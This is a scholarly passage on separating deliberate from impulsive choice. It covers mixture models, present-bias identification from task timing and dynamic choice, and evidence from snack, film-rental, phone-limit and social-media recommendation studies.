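Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, begin with the population. A type in their framework is any pattern of choice, and the observer sees only the total choices from a single menu. They write

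p = Mπ

where p lists the share of choices that each option receives, each column of M gives one type's chances of choosing each option, and π gives the share of each type. The observer must know in advance which options each type could ever choose. A vegan, for instance, never chooses the cheese.

They prove that p determines π for almost all values of the chances in M if each type can be matched with a different option that it might choose. If no such matching exists, the shares cannot be recovered for any values. So there must be at least as many options as types, and the types must differ enough in what they can choose.

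The original dessert record meets this matching condition. Suppose one type deliberately takes fruit every time, and the other acts on impulse and might take either dessert. We can match the first type with fruit and the second with cake. But to calculate the deliberate share, the observer must also know how often impulse leads to cake, and the matching condition does not determine this. The calculation also requires knowing that the deliberate type never takes cake, which the observer cannot establish from the dessert record.

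Masatlioglu and Vu infer the deliberate favourite from the data, but they need many menus, a constant α and Luce's rule for impulse. Kops and colleagues need only one menu and no particular rule, but the observer must know what each type can choose. Their types can be different people or different states of one person, so finding the shares would not show whether the conflict is between individuals or within them.

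Under stronger conditions, Kops and colleagues can recover M as well as π from choices made on several occasions, because a type that persists makes one choice correlate with the next. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) gives an example of two different mixtures that produce identical choices from pairs and menus of three. Its method similarly uses several comparisons that come from the same component.

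Such methods suit differences between people better than conflict within one person. If someone's state changes at random before every choice, their choices are independent and there is no correlation to use. But if a mood lasts for a few minutes, several quick choices in a row might all come from the same component. Researchers could look for this in data from an app that records whole sessions, though they would have to assume that the mood does not change halfway through.

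### When the consistent component is a habit

Even a perfect estimate for one person would only separate a component that follows a fixed ranking from one that chooses at random. Masatlioglu and Vu call the first deliberate because careful thought should lead to the best option, and the second impulsive because quick judgements are noisy. They avoid the label swap possible in the session-length model only by assuming that deliberation is more consistent than impulse.

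Habits can be more consistent than careful thought. Suppose that on a fifth of days a customer takes fruit out of old habit, and would take cake if there were no fruit. On other days they think about what they would enjoy, and their choice varies but is rarely fruit. Their record would be the same as that of the first person in the example, but the ranking would describe their habit and the weights would describe their considered judgement. A canteen that promoted fruit for their sake would be making a mistake, and the popularity ranking that put fruit last would have been right.

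Randomness does not have to come from impulse, either. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model in which random choices are the best someone can do with a limited capacity to process information. A person who deliberates over four similar pension plans might reasonably choose different ones on different days.

The payments data illustrate the difficulty. In the published fit, the 10-guilder payment due in seven weeks has 52% of the impulse weight, and the 7-guilder payment due in one week has 0.5%. Taken literally, the labels imply that these people prefer the earlier money on reflection but feel an impulsive urge to wait for more. It is at least as plausible that the noisy component reflects some thought about the larger sum, and swapping the labels would leave every fitted value unchanged.

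A good fit does not show which component is deliberate, either. The model also fit the mate choices of túngara frogs better than logit did, with an adjusted R² of 0.85 against 0.76, but few people would take this as evidence that frogs deliberate. To identify the deliberate component, an observer would need some sign of when the person was deliberating, such as choices made before and after a prompt to think again.

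## Inferring present bias from when people act

Masatlioglu and Vu treat impulse as randomness. Economists who study saving, dieting and unfinished paperwork more often treat it as extra weight on the present. In this view, impulse has a predictable effect: people do pleasant things sooner and unpleasant things later. It might therefore be possible to infer the strength of impulse from when people file their taxes or pay their parking fines.

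### Extra weight on the present

The usual formula is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson applied to individual decisions in 1997. Let u₀ be how good today is for the person, u₁ how good tomorrow will be, and so on, with effort counting as negative. The person tries to maximise

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The long-run discount factor δ makes each day count slightly less than the day before. The present-bias factor β also multiplies the weight of every day after today. When β is 1, the person is time-consistent, so a plan that looks best today will still look best tomorrow unless circumstances change. When β is below 1, the person puts extra weight on today, and tomorrow they will put the same extra weight on that day instead.

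In a well-known example from Richard Thaler in 1981, some people prefer one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but also prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. Suppose β = 0.4 and δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. One apple today is worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth 0.8, so the person takes the one. Seen from a year away, the same options are worth 0.4 and 0.8, so the person plans to wait, but will abandon the plan when the year is up. Because β reduces the value of both distant options equally, only δ, of the two parameters, affects the choice between them. This is the usual reason for assigning δ to the deliberate component and β to impulse.

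Such a reversal does not prove that β is below 1. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) presents a model in which partly random discounting produces reversals. A time-consistent person may also change a plan after learning something new. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* that this explanation is very hard to rule out.

Behaviour also depends on whether people foresee their own bias. Suppose a chore must be finished by Wednesday, and would take 7 units of effort on Monday, 10 on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. On Tuesday, the person compares 10 units now with 15 tomorrow, which count as 7.5, and puts the chore off. A sophisticated person foresees this on Monday, compares 7 units now with 7.5 for Wednesday, and does the chore at once. A naive person expects to have no present bias from Tuesday on, and so to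 do the chore that day. On Monday, Tuesday's 10 units count as only 5, so they wait, and end up doing the chore on Wednesday, when it takes more than twice as much effort as on Monday. Partially naive people expect some bias, but less than they will have.

If the chore took 9 units on Monday, the sophisticated person would wait too, but would be glad if someone moved the deadline to Tuesday. This version of the example comes from *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019).

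### Waiting for a cheaper day

In that example the person knew in advance how much effort each day would require. More often, people don't know how busy or tired they will be until the day comes. That gives even a perfectly patient person a reason to wait, because tomorrow may be easier. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) examines whether an analyst can distinguish this kind of waiting from procrastination.

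In their model, a person has to complete a task by a deadline or incur a penalty afterwards. The net benefit or cost of doing the task is drawn independently each day from the same distribution. As in Koopmans' thought experiment, the analyst knows the exact probability that the person does the task on each day if it is still undone. The only unknowns are the person's preferences and the distribution.

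Take a task with three days to complete it, a later penalty of 20 units and δ = 1. The person does the task if the effort it requires that day is below some threshold. Call the thresholds e₁, e₂ and e₃. On the last day, the alternative is the penalty, so

e₃ = β × 20

On the earlier days, a sophisticated person's thresholds are

e₂ = β × g₃ + (1 − p₃) × e₃

e₁ = β × g₂ + (1 − p₂) × e₂

Here p₃ is the probability of doing the task on day three if it is still undone, and g₃ is the average effort spent on it that day, counted as zero if the person does not do it. p₂ and g₂ are defined the same way for day two. Each formula adds the effort the person expects to spend the next day, reduced by β, to the cost of ending that day with the task still undone.

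Now compare two people. One has no present bias, and the other has a β of 0.5 but finds the task less tiring on most days:

| Chance on any day | Effort for the patient person (β = 1) | Effort for the present-biased person (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 12 | 5 |
| 20% | 18 | 8 |
| 40% | 24 | 24 |

The patient person's thresholds for the three days are 11.44, 14.4 and 20. The present-biased person's are 3.84, 5.4 and 10. On day one, each will do the task only if it is the easiest kind of day. On day two they will also accept the second easiest kind, and on day three the third. Both therefore complete the task with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60% on the three days. The present-biased person here is sophisticated. A naive person with a β of 0.5 and the same efforts would differ only in the day-one threshold, which would be 3.56, and would have the same three probabilities.

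The two people wait for different reasons. If acting on day one would take 12 units, the patient person waits because waiting would take 11.44 on average, including the possible penalty. The sophisticated present-biased person waits even if day one would take 5 units and waiting would take about 7.7 on average, which is a mistake by their own long-run standard. The analyst can't tell from the completion record which of the two they are observing.

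Heidhues and Strack prove that this always happens. For any completion probabilities that never fall from one day to the next and lie strictly between 0 and 1, any penalty, and any β and δ up to 1, some distribution of costs and benefits makes a sophisticated person with that β and δ produce exactly those probabilities. They prove the same for a fully naive person when δ is below 1 and there is a genuine penalty. The data here do not narrow β or δ at all, whereas the dessert record at least put an upper limit on the deliberate share α. The theorems do not cover partially naive people, for whom the mathematics is harder, but Heidhues and Strack doubt that the economics differs.

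The proof for sophisticated people sets the possible payoffs equal to the person's thresholds and chooses the probability of each payoff so that the completion probability matches the data on every day. This gives a set of linear equations that can be solved one day at a time. That method isn't available for naive people, so their proof needs a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable payoff distribution exists.

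Completion times can refute the model as a whole. As the deadline approaches, fewer chances of an easy day remain, so waiting becomes less attractive for everyone in the model. If one person's probability of acting, given that they hadn't yet acted, fell over time, the assumption of independent draws from one distribution, or quasi-hyperbolic discounting itself, would have to be wrong. This test needs data on individuals, because a group's completion rate can fall even when no member's does. For example, if half of a population always acts on the first of three days and half always waits for the last, the daily rates among those who haven't yet acted are 50%, 0% and 100%.

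Because the value of waiting declines steadily in this model, nobody wants an earlier deadline, even if they know they are present-biased. A later deadline always leaves more chances of an easy day, so turning down an earlier one is not evidence of patience.

### A patient person who looks present-biased

An analyst could try to get around the theorem by assuming a particular shape for the distribution. Heidhues and Strack illustrate the danger of this with a parent who has promised to take a child to a play, which the parent would enjoy on a quiet evening but find a burden on a busy one. In their calculation, the parent must go on one of five evenings. The parent's true β and δ are both 1, and the value of going is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The chances of going on each evening, if the parent has not yet gone, are then about 26%, 30%, 38%, 50% and 100%.

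The analyst knows these probabilities, the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, and the fact that δ is 1. Only the shape of the distribution is a guess. These are the values of β that come closest to the completion probabilities:

| Shape the analyst assumes | β if the parent is naive | β if the parent is sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.817 | 0.819 |
| Logistic | 0.757 | 0.761 |
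| Extreme value | 0.561 | 0.570 |

Every estimate shows a present bias that the parent does not have. If the payoffs really were normal, a patient parent would often wait for an exceptionally good evening, because the distribution's long tails would always make one possible. Such a parent would go on the first three evenings with probabilities of only 21%, 26% and 35%. The real parent goes sooner, and a model that wrongly assumes normal payoffs can fit this behaviour only by treating it as eagerness for an immediate reward.

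Some of the wrong models fit better than others. With the normal distribution, the fitted probabilities are within about 0.3 percentage points of the true ones on every evening, and an analyst would typically need more than 200,000 completed tasks to favour the true model by 20 to 1. The extreme-value model has both the worst estimate of β and the worst fit, and about 700 tasks would be enough to reject it at the same odds. An analyst who compared these three shapes and kept the best would still conclude that the parent is naive, with a β of about 0.82, and would get the right answer only by also trying the uniform distribution.

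Longer records don't solve the problem. In the published version, Heidhues and Strack report that estimates of β from 30 or 60 periods are still well below 1. In a variant where the person really is naive, with a β of 0.9, the estimates move further from the truth as the number of periods grows. Knowing the mean and variance would not be enough either if the analyst cannot observe the penalty, because a perfectly patient person can then produce any rising completion profile with whatever mean and variance the analyst specifies.

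Even the right shape for the cost distribution may not help much in practice. In another of Heidhues and Strack's examples, two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One has a β of 1 and the other a β of 0.8, and their costs of paying follow log-normal distributions with different parameters. Their completion probabilities differ by less than half a percentage point on every day, and both have about a 73% chance of paying on the last day if they have not yet done so. Completion near the deadline therefore does not indicate present bias in this example, although Heidhues and Strack mention earlier research that took it as an indication.

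Real parking tickets often have several deadlines, with a further penalty for missing each. The proof doesn't directly apply to them, because the incentive to pay falls after each deadline and then builds up again. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, therefore tested the idea with numerical examples. In one, with deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60 and a penalty of 20 for missing each, a patient person and a naive person with a β of 0.8 behave almost identically. For the patient person, 1% of days are costless and the rest have costs spread evenly up to about 1,485. For the naive person, 0.9% of days are costless and costs go up to about 1,090. Unlimited data would distinguish the two, but Heffetz and colleagues judge the differences too small to detect in practice.

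They also consider forgetting, because someone who has lost track of a ticket leaves it unpaid, just as a procrastinator does. Rapid forgetting can make payment rates fall when the next deadline is far off, which present bias alone cannot do in these models. But a mix of prompt and slow payers would produce the same decline.

### What people would pay to be rid of the task

Completion times show only whether a day's effort was above or below the person's threshold. If the analyst could also observe the threshold, the data would rule out some values of β. Heidhues and Strack suggest asking people at the end of each day how much they would pay to be rid of the task, for example by having someone else file their taxes. If the person is sophisticated and weighs money paid now just as they weigh effort now, their answer equals the threshold.

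In the three-day example, the patient person would pay 11.44, 14.4 and 20 at the ends of the three days. The formulas for the thresholds then give

β × g₃ = 14.4 − 0.4 × 20 = 6.4

β × g₂ = 11.44 − 0.6 × 14.4 = 2.8

The difference between them, 3.6, is β times the difference between g₃ and g₂. g₃ and g₂ differ only because of the kind of day that the person accepts on day three but not on day two. Such days have a 20% chance, and their effort must lie between the two thresholds, 14.4 and 20. So g₃ − g₂ is between 2.88 and 4, and β is between 0.9 and 1.25. The same calculation for the sophisticated present-biased person gives a β between 0.4 and 0.74. The two ranges do not overlap, so the analyst can now distinguish two people whose completion times were identical.

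The arithmetic reflects a difference in how quickly the value of waiting falls as the deadline approaches. A patient person who often waits must expect some days to be much easier than others. Each lost chance of an easy day then matters, so the value of waiting falls quickly. If present bias causes the delay, days need not differ so much, and the value falls more slowly.

This evidence can rule out a strong bias but is less useful for detecting a moderate one. When Heidhues and Strack apply the method to a time-consistent person with five periods and uniform payoffs, any β between 0.82 and 1.28 fits, even if the analyst knows that δ is 1. With 20 periods, the range for β becomes very narrow if δ is known. If δ is unknown, the analyst still can't reject a β of 0.84, because a lower β combined with a different δ fits the same data. The 20-period results also assume exact answers about willingness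 to pay in every period, which ordinary logs of completion times don't contain.

### Choices with different futures

Many decisions, unlike a task done once, are made repeatedly and affect later ones. For example, a household buys groceries every week, and each purchase affects what it will want later. Economists analyse such decisions with dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person repeatedly picks one of a few options, and each choice affects the situation, or state, they will be in next. An option's immediate appeal is the sum of a utility that depends on the state and a random shock. The analyst observes the states and the choices.

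This data alone does not determine β and δ. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that for any β and δ, some set of utilities fits a sophisticated person's choices perfectly. People may choose an option because they enjoy it now or because it benefits them later. Whatever weight the analyst puts on the future, they can adjust the immediate utilities to fit the same choices.

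Their remedy is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that something affects the future consequences of a choice but not its immediate utility. They illustrate it with margarine. A household's immediate enjoyment of brand A depends on the price of A and on which brand it bought last, but not on the price of brand B. But today's price of B helps predict tomorrow's, and buying A today makes the household more attached to A. If a household cared only about today, a change in the price of B would not affect how often it chose A relative to another spread, such as butter, so any effect must come from concern about the future.

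One such comparison is not enough to identify both β and δ. In the second-to-last period, the person weighs the last period by βδ, so choices made then identify only the product. An earlier choice brings in a third period, with weight βδ². With two suitable restrictions, β and δ must solve two polynomial equations whose coefficients come from the data. Apart from special cases, these equations have a limited number of solutions. For example, there are at most four when there are three periods and both restrictions are in the first.

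Even when β and δ are identified in this sense, they may still be hard to estimate. Suppose one person has β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, and another has β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. The first person's weights on three successive periods are 1, 0.4 and 0.2, and the second person's are 1, 0.4 and 0.32. Both give the next period the same weight, so only the weight on the period after it can distinguish them.

Abbring and colleagues simulated this case with a million people, three periods and six states. Their method recovered both β and δ correctly from the exact choice probabilities. With simulated choices, the estimates from 100 data sets were scattered along the curve β × δ = 0.4, so the data determined the product fairly precisely but left the individual values very uncertain. The return-time model had the same weakness when its decay rates were close together. When Abbring and colleagues fitted a model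 without present bias to their simulated data, it gave a δ of 0.40. An analyst who relied on that model would conclude that these people care little about the future even on reflection, when much of their impatience is present bias.

They attribute the difficulty to the kind of evidence the restrictions provide. Thaler's apple example presents the same trade-off at two distances in time, so a reversal is easy to see. In a dynamic choice model, a reversal appears only as a conflict between two equations, each of which depends on a whole sequence of expected later choices.

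### An approaching horizon

Tsubota's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2022) instead uses how choices change over time. It assumes that the utility of each option in each state stays the same from year to year, and that the person's planning horizon has an end, such as retirement. If the person chooses differently in the same state as the end approaches, the change must come from having less time left. These changes from period to period determine a single value for each of β and δ.

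The result holds only if the analyst observes at least 3J − 1 periods, where J is the number of states (5 periods for two states, 14 for five). The person must also be sophisticated, the analyst must know of at least J − 1 pairs of options or states with equal utility, and the choice probabilities must vary enough over time.

Tsubota's simulations used five states, two options and 16 periods, with a true β of 0.85 and a true δ of 0.9. The standard error of the estimate of β was 0.30 with 2,000 people and 0.20 with 10,000, which is more than the gap of 0.15 between the true β and 1. If the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an analyst would need about 150,000 people to reduce it to 0.05. Tsubota describes the estimator's performance as good, and the average estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. But a single data set of 10,000 people could easily make a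 present-biased population look time-consistent.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

Heidhues and Strack also assume that payoffs do not change with time and that there is a final period, yet they find that any value of β can fit the data. The main difference is that they do not assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the random shocks. Tsubota assumes an extreme-value distribution, and Abbring and colleagues assume either that or another known distribution.

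| Result | Shape of the random part | Restrictions on utility | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidhues and Strack, completion times only | Unknown | Same distribution every day | Nothing about β or δ |
| Heidhues and Strack, with willingness to pay | Unknown | Same distribution every day | A range of values |
| Abbring and colleagues, no restrictions | Known | None | Nothing about β or δ |
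| Abbring and colleagues, two exclusion restrictions | Known | Equal utility in certain pairs of states | Usually a finite number of pairs of β and δ |
| Tsubota | Known | Constant over time, with some utilities equal | One pair of β and δ |

An analyst who doesn't know how the random part varies, or how utility depends on the situation, can't identify β. Knowing the shape of the shocks' distribution can remove this impossibility. Heidhues and Strack note that in their own task problem, completion times would determine a naive person's β if the shocks were logistic with a known variance and δ were also known.

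Researchers usually assume the extreme-value distribution because it makes the calculations easy, and they rarely have independent evidence for it. In the example of the parent and the play, that assumption gave a perfectly patient person a β of about 0.56. The positive theorems are correct, but a β estimated using them is only as reliable as the assumed distribution.

Heffetz and colleagues recommend looking for circumstances that affect behaviour mainly through one mechanism. Paying a parking ticket takes effort now, while the penalty for delay comes later. Someone with a β of 0.8 should react to 10 extra units of effort as strongly as to 12.5 extra units of later penalty, while a patient person would react equally to equal amounts. If effort and penalties varied independently, an analyst could compare the two reactions. But Heffetz and colleagues expect such data to be rare because effort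 is hard to observe. Abbring and colleagues think it may be more promising to study whether people are willing to restrict their own later choices.

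## Data that mark a choice as deliberate

Someone who sets a limit on tomorrow's screen time decides before the temptation arrives. If an observer knew which choices people made at such moments, they could see the deliberate component separately, and the label swap would disappear. Such data exist but are scarcer than ordinary logs. Each kind relies on the assumption that its mark, such as an early decision or a survey answer, indicates deliberation.

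### Choosing a week ahead

A simple way to get marked data is to ask people twice. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a choice of free snacks, either fruit or something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. The employees chose a week ahead. When the researchers returned with the snacks, they let everyone choose again without mentioning the earlier choice.

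About half of the 200 employees chose fruit in advance, but only about 17% took it on the day. About 70 of the 99 who had first picked fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while about five of the other 101 switched to fruit.

Present bias can produce this pattern, as it did with Thaler's apples. People enjoy chocolate at once, while more of the benefit of fruit comes later, so on the day β lowers the value of fruit more than that of chocolate. A week ahead, β reduces the value of both equally, so the advance choice shows what the person prefers without present bias.

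In the dessert record, a person took cake on 60% of days. If the same person picks fruit when asked a week ahead, and that choice is deliberate, we can rule out the explanations in which the person deliberately prefers cake. The canteen would then know to promote fruit. The deliberate share α could still be anything up to 0.4, because one advance choice gives no information about how often the person deliberates at lunchtime.

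The advance choice may not be free of impulse, however. Read and van Leeuwen approached some employees after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and varied the delivery time in the same way. The last column follows from the switching rates they report:

| When choosing in advance | At delivery | Chose fruit in advance | Took fruit on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 8% |
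| Satisfied | Hungry | 44% | 12% |
| Hungry | Satisfied | 56% | 18% |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 74% | 30% |

Among people choosing a snack to receive after lunch a week later, 74% of those who chose after lunch picked fruit, compared with 56% of those who chose while hungry. Hunger on the afternoon of the choice has no bearing on what is good to eat after lunch a week later, so appetite at the time must have affected the choice. An observer who treated every advance choice as deliberate would infer different preferences depending on the time of day people chose.

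An advance choice can also be uninformed. Someone who has just eaten may fail to imagine being hungry, and the later choice is then the better guide to what they want. Read and van Leeuwen reply that this cannot explain the top and bottom rows of the table. The employees in those rows were in the same state of hunger both times and could predict their later appetite from their current one, yet they too switched away from fruit.

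### When noise looks like a change of mind

People also answer inconsistently for no particular reason, and this can look like a conflict between two preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) examines experiments that measure attitudes to risk both by asking people to choose between gambles and by asking them to value gambles. The two methods often give different results. This can happen even when every preference is stable, if people differ from one another and one method is noisier, though many researchers have taken it as evidence that people have no stable preferences. The basic version of the paper's model requires only that each person favours the same option more than half the time under both methods. Even under much stricter assumptions, only 20% of 323 earlier experiments gave results that were statistically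 distinguishable from stable preferences.

The snack data can pass the same test. Take the employees who were satisfied both times, 74% of whom chose fruit in advance and 30% on the day. Suppose half of them always prefer fruit and half always prefer an unhealthy snack, but their choices are noisy:

| | Chooses fruit in advance | Takes fruit on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers fruit | 99% | 60% |
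| Prefers an unhealthy snack | 49% | 0% |
| Whole group | 74% | 30% |

Under this account, nobody's preference changes, and the predicted totals match the observed ones. It also predicts that 60% of those who first chose fruit will switch, close to the 62% who did.

This example works only if the people who prefer fruit choose erratically mainly on the day, and the others only in advance. Noise that pushes everyone towards fruit a week ahead and towards chocolate on the day is hard to distinguish from present bias. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a pull towards unhealthy snacks at the moment of eating. It is weaker evidence about how many people prefer fruit on reflection. That share would be 74% if we take the advance choices at face value, but it is 50% in this example.

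Linking several answers from the same person allows a sharper test of whether preferences are stable. O'Donoghue and colleagues did this and, assuming that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of choices. But the deviations had no consistent direction overall, so they do not support a general claim that one method reveals people's real attitude to risk.

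### Films that people rent and leave unwatched

Online film rental used to produce linked choices routinely. Customers listed the films they wanted, received them by post, and decided each evening what to watch. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) analysed four months of records from the Australian company Quickflix, covering 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals. Customers could keep three discs at a time for as long as they liked.

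The researchers scored each film on how much people feel they should watch it, as with a documentary, rather than simply want to watch it, as with an action film. Volunteers rated 500 films, and the researchers used those ratings, along with features such as genre and age, to predict scores for the rest of the catalogue.

Customers kept a film about 2% longer if it was one standard deviation further towards the "should" end. Milkman and colleagues also studied 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other. Customers returned the second film first in 13.3% of pairs where the first film had the higher "should" score, and in 11.3% of pairs where it had the lower one.

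The difference is in the direction that present bias predicts, but it is small. Customers leave a documentary on the shelf and watch a thriller only slightly more often than they do the opposite, so a single reversal is almost no evidence of impulse. The scores add more uncertainty because they came from American volunteers with an average age of 25, and customers differ in whether they see a given documentary as worthy or as entertainment.

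Customers might also have had good reasons to keep serious films longer, such as waiting for a free evening. But Milkman and colleagues found that the delay shrank as customers gained experience, which would be odd if waiting had been best all along. They interpret this as customers learning about their own present bias. The delay could also have shrunk because customers gradually discovered that they did not much like documentaries and stopped ordering the ones they would have left unwatched. In that case, the early orders were uninformed, and the evening choices were the better guide to what customers preferred.

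### Limits that people set for themselves

An advance choice that the person can freely reverse may reflect only a passing wish. A person who restricts their later options gives up flexibility, so this choice is a stronger sign that they expect to act against their own plans. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used such choices to estimate how much phone use is due to self-control problems, meaning use beyond what people would have chosen in advance.

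About 2,000 American adults took part in a 2020 experiment, installing an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily limit for each app. Limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override them immediately. Nobody was paid to use the limits, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept using the feature into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 minutes a day less on the apps than the other participants did, a reduction of 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature.

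A separate random group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less during the payments, 19 minutes less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The reduction outlasted the payments, which suggests that use is partly a habit, so using an app less now reduces demand for it later.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model of habit and self-control. It implies that without self-control problems, people would use these apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. The limits directly account for 22 of those minutes. The other 26 come from habit, because in the model overuse today raises demand on later days. That estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how fast habits fade. The model also assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely.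 If they removed only some, the true share would be higher.

The effect varies widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief about the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also warn that platforms have changed since 2020, particularly as short videos have grown. The participants were not representative of American adults, but reweighting the sample to match the population raises the estimate.

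Limits can reveal only the problems that people foresee, so a fully naive person would set none. Participants in this sample seem to have been only slightly naive. Those without the extra features underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%.

A harder objection is that the experiment itself may partly explain the limits people set. The surveys asked participants about their ideal use and then guided them through setting limits to match. Allcott and colleagues expect that the feature would have had a smaller effect without these steps. Some participants may therefore have set limits to match an answer they gave to please the researchers. But participants who wanted only to please the researchers could have dropped the limits after a week or two, and most participants kept them. Those who showed more demand for limits also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger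 wish to cut down. A bias towards virtuous answers could affect all these measures, but it would have to have persisted for three months while the limits were locking people out of their apps.

### One click as an anchor

Most platforms cannot run such an experiment on every user, but they do have occasional statements of what people want. Kleinberg and colleagues propose combining a few of these, in the form of survey answers, with a large behavioural record. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, develop a related method in detail, using clicks on Twitter's "See less often" button. They call this click an anchor because it ties ordinary behaviour, such as opening or replying, to the unobserved fact of whether the user valued the item.

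Suppose the platform sends 1,000 notifications, and the analyst assumes that users value 500 of them. Users open 200 of the valued notifications and 50 of the others, and they click "See less often" on 20 of those they open. If nobody clicks it on a notification they value, all 20 clicks fall on the 50 that were opened but not valued, a rate of 40%.

Now suppose users replied to 40 of the opened notifications and clicked "See less often" on 4 of those. If the clicking rate for unvalued notifications is still 40%, then 4/0.4 = 10 of the 40 were unvalued and users valued the other 30. The analyst can therefore infer, without asking users why they replied, that they valued 75% of the notifications they replied to.

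The key independence assumption is that a click on the button is equally strong evidence about value whatever the user did before it:

P(valued | click, earlier behaviour) = P(valued | click)

Milli and colleagues set this probability to zero for Twitter, which makes the equation hold automatically. The estimates then depend on assumptions about which behaviours affect the chance of a click. The example allows opening a notification to affect this chance, but assumes that replying affects it only through value. If people who reply in anger click the button 80% of the time, the 4 clicks imply only 5 unvalued notifications, and the estimate for replies should have been 88%.

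Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of notifications, covering millions of users. Their first realistic version left out the fact that people are more likely to click "See less often" after opening a notification, probably because they want to look before they judge. In that version, most kinds of engagement appeared to be evidence against value. For instance, opening a notification from inside the app lowered the probability of value from the assumed 50% to 32%. Once they included the link between opening a notification and clicking "See less often", the same action raised the probability to 65%, and a reply raised it to 93%.

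The made-up example fails in the same way. Suppose users also click the button on 10 notifications they have not opened. That makes 30 clicks on 500 unvalued notifications, or 6%. An analyst who ignored the effect of opening would divide the 4 clicks by 0.06 and estimate 67 unvalued notifications among 40, which is impossible. A smaller error could give a plausible answer and go unnoticed.

The method also requires estimates of how often people open notifications they value and notifications they don't. Milli and colleagues estimated these rates by comparing notifications selected by an algorithm with notifications sent at random, assuming that users valued half of the selected ones and none of the random ones. They describe this step as a rough heuristic. The ordering of behaviours is therefore more credible than the exact percentages, but Milli and colleagues did not check even the ordering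 against independent evidence, such as survey answers.

The choice of anchor also matters. Milli and colleagues decided against the "favourite" button because people also press it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. "See less often" is less ambiguous, but it doesn't necessarily mark a considered judgement, since someone might click it out of irritation at a post they would later be glad to have read.

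### What people say they want to see

Researchers can ask people directly what they value. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for every tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

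Overall, people rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so users spent more time there while being shown political tweets they said they wanted less. The algorithm also showed more tweets that expressed anger or hostility towards the reader's political opponents.

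The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the tweets that person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds.

The usual objection to surveys is that answers can be aspirational. People may ask for documentaries because they would like to be the sort of person who watches them. This result is less open to that objection because people were judging particular tweets, which leaves less room for wishful thinking than a general question does. If they had been trying to look fair-minded, they would probably have rejected attacks on their opponents as well. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, and not only a reflex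 that algorithms exploit.

The design limits the findings. Each person chose from only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had already selected, so they may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. Rating so many tweets may also have tired people, although the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks.

A newer approach lets people state their wishes in ordinary language. CTRL-Rec (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) accepts requests such as "Movies with inclement weather" and uses a language model to judge how well each item fits. It then combines that judgement with predictions based on the person's past behaviour, using a weight that sets how much the request counts relative to that history.

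Carroll and colleagues tested written requests with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd. Each user spent eight minutes looking for films with the requests and eight minutes with only the usual filters for genre and decade. Users rated their satisfaction at 5.7 out of 7 with requests and 4.9 without. They marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with requests and 14% without, which was not a significant difference.

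Stated wishes improved satisfaction without an apparent loss of engagement, though 19 film enthusiasts are too few to rule out a moderate loss. The study also measured engagement by clicks on an "Interested" button, which record plans to watch, not actual viewing. Quickflix customers made similar plans when they ordered documentaries. To find out whether the requests were aspirational, researchers would have to follow people long enough to see which films they watched and whether they were glad they did.

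### A pause before choosing

Another way to mark deliberation is to interrupt the person and see whether they change their mind. The phone app one sec, for example, makes people wait a moment when they try to open an app they want to use less, then lets them turn back.

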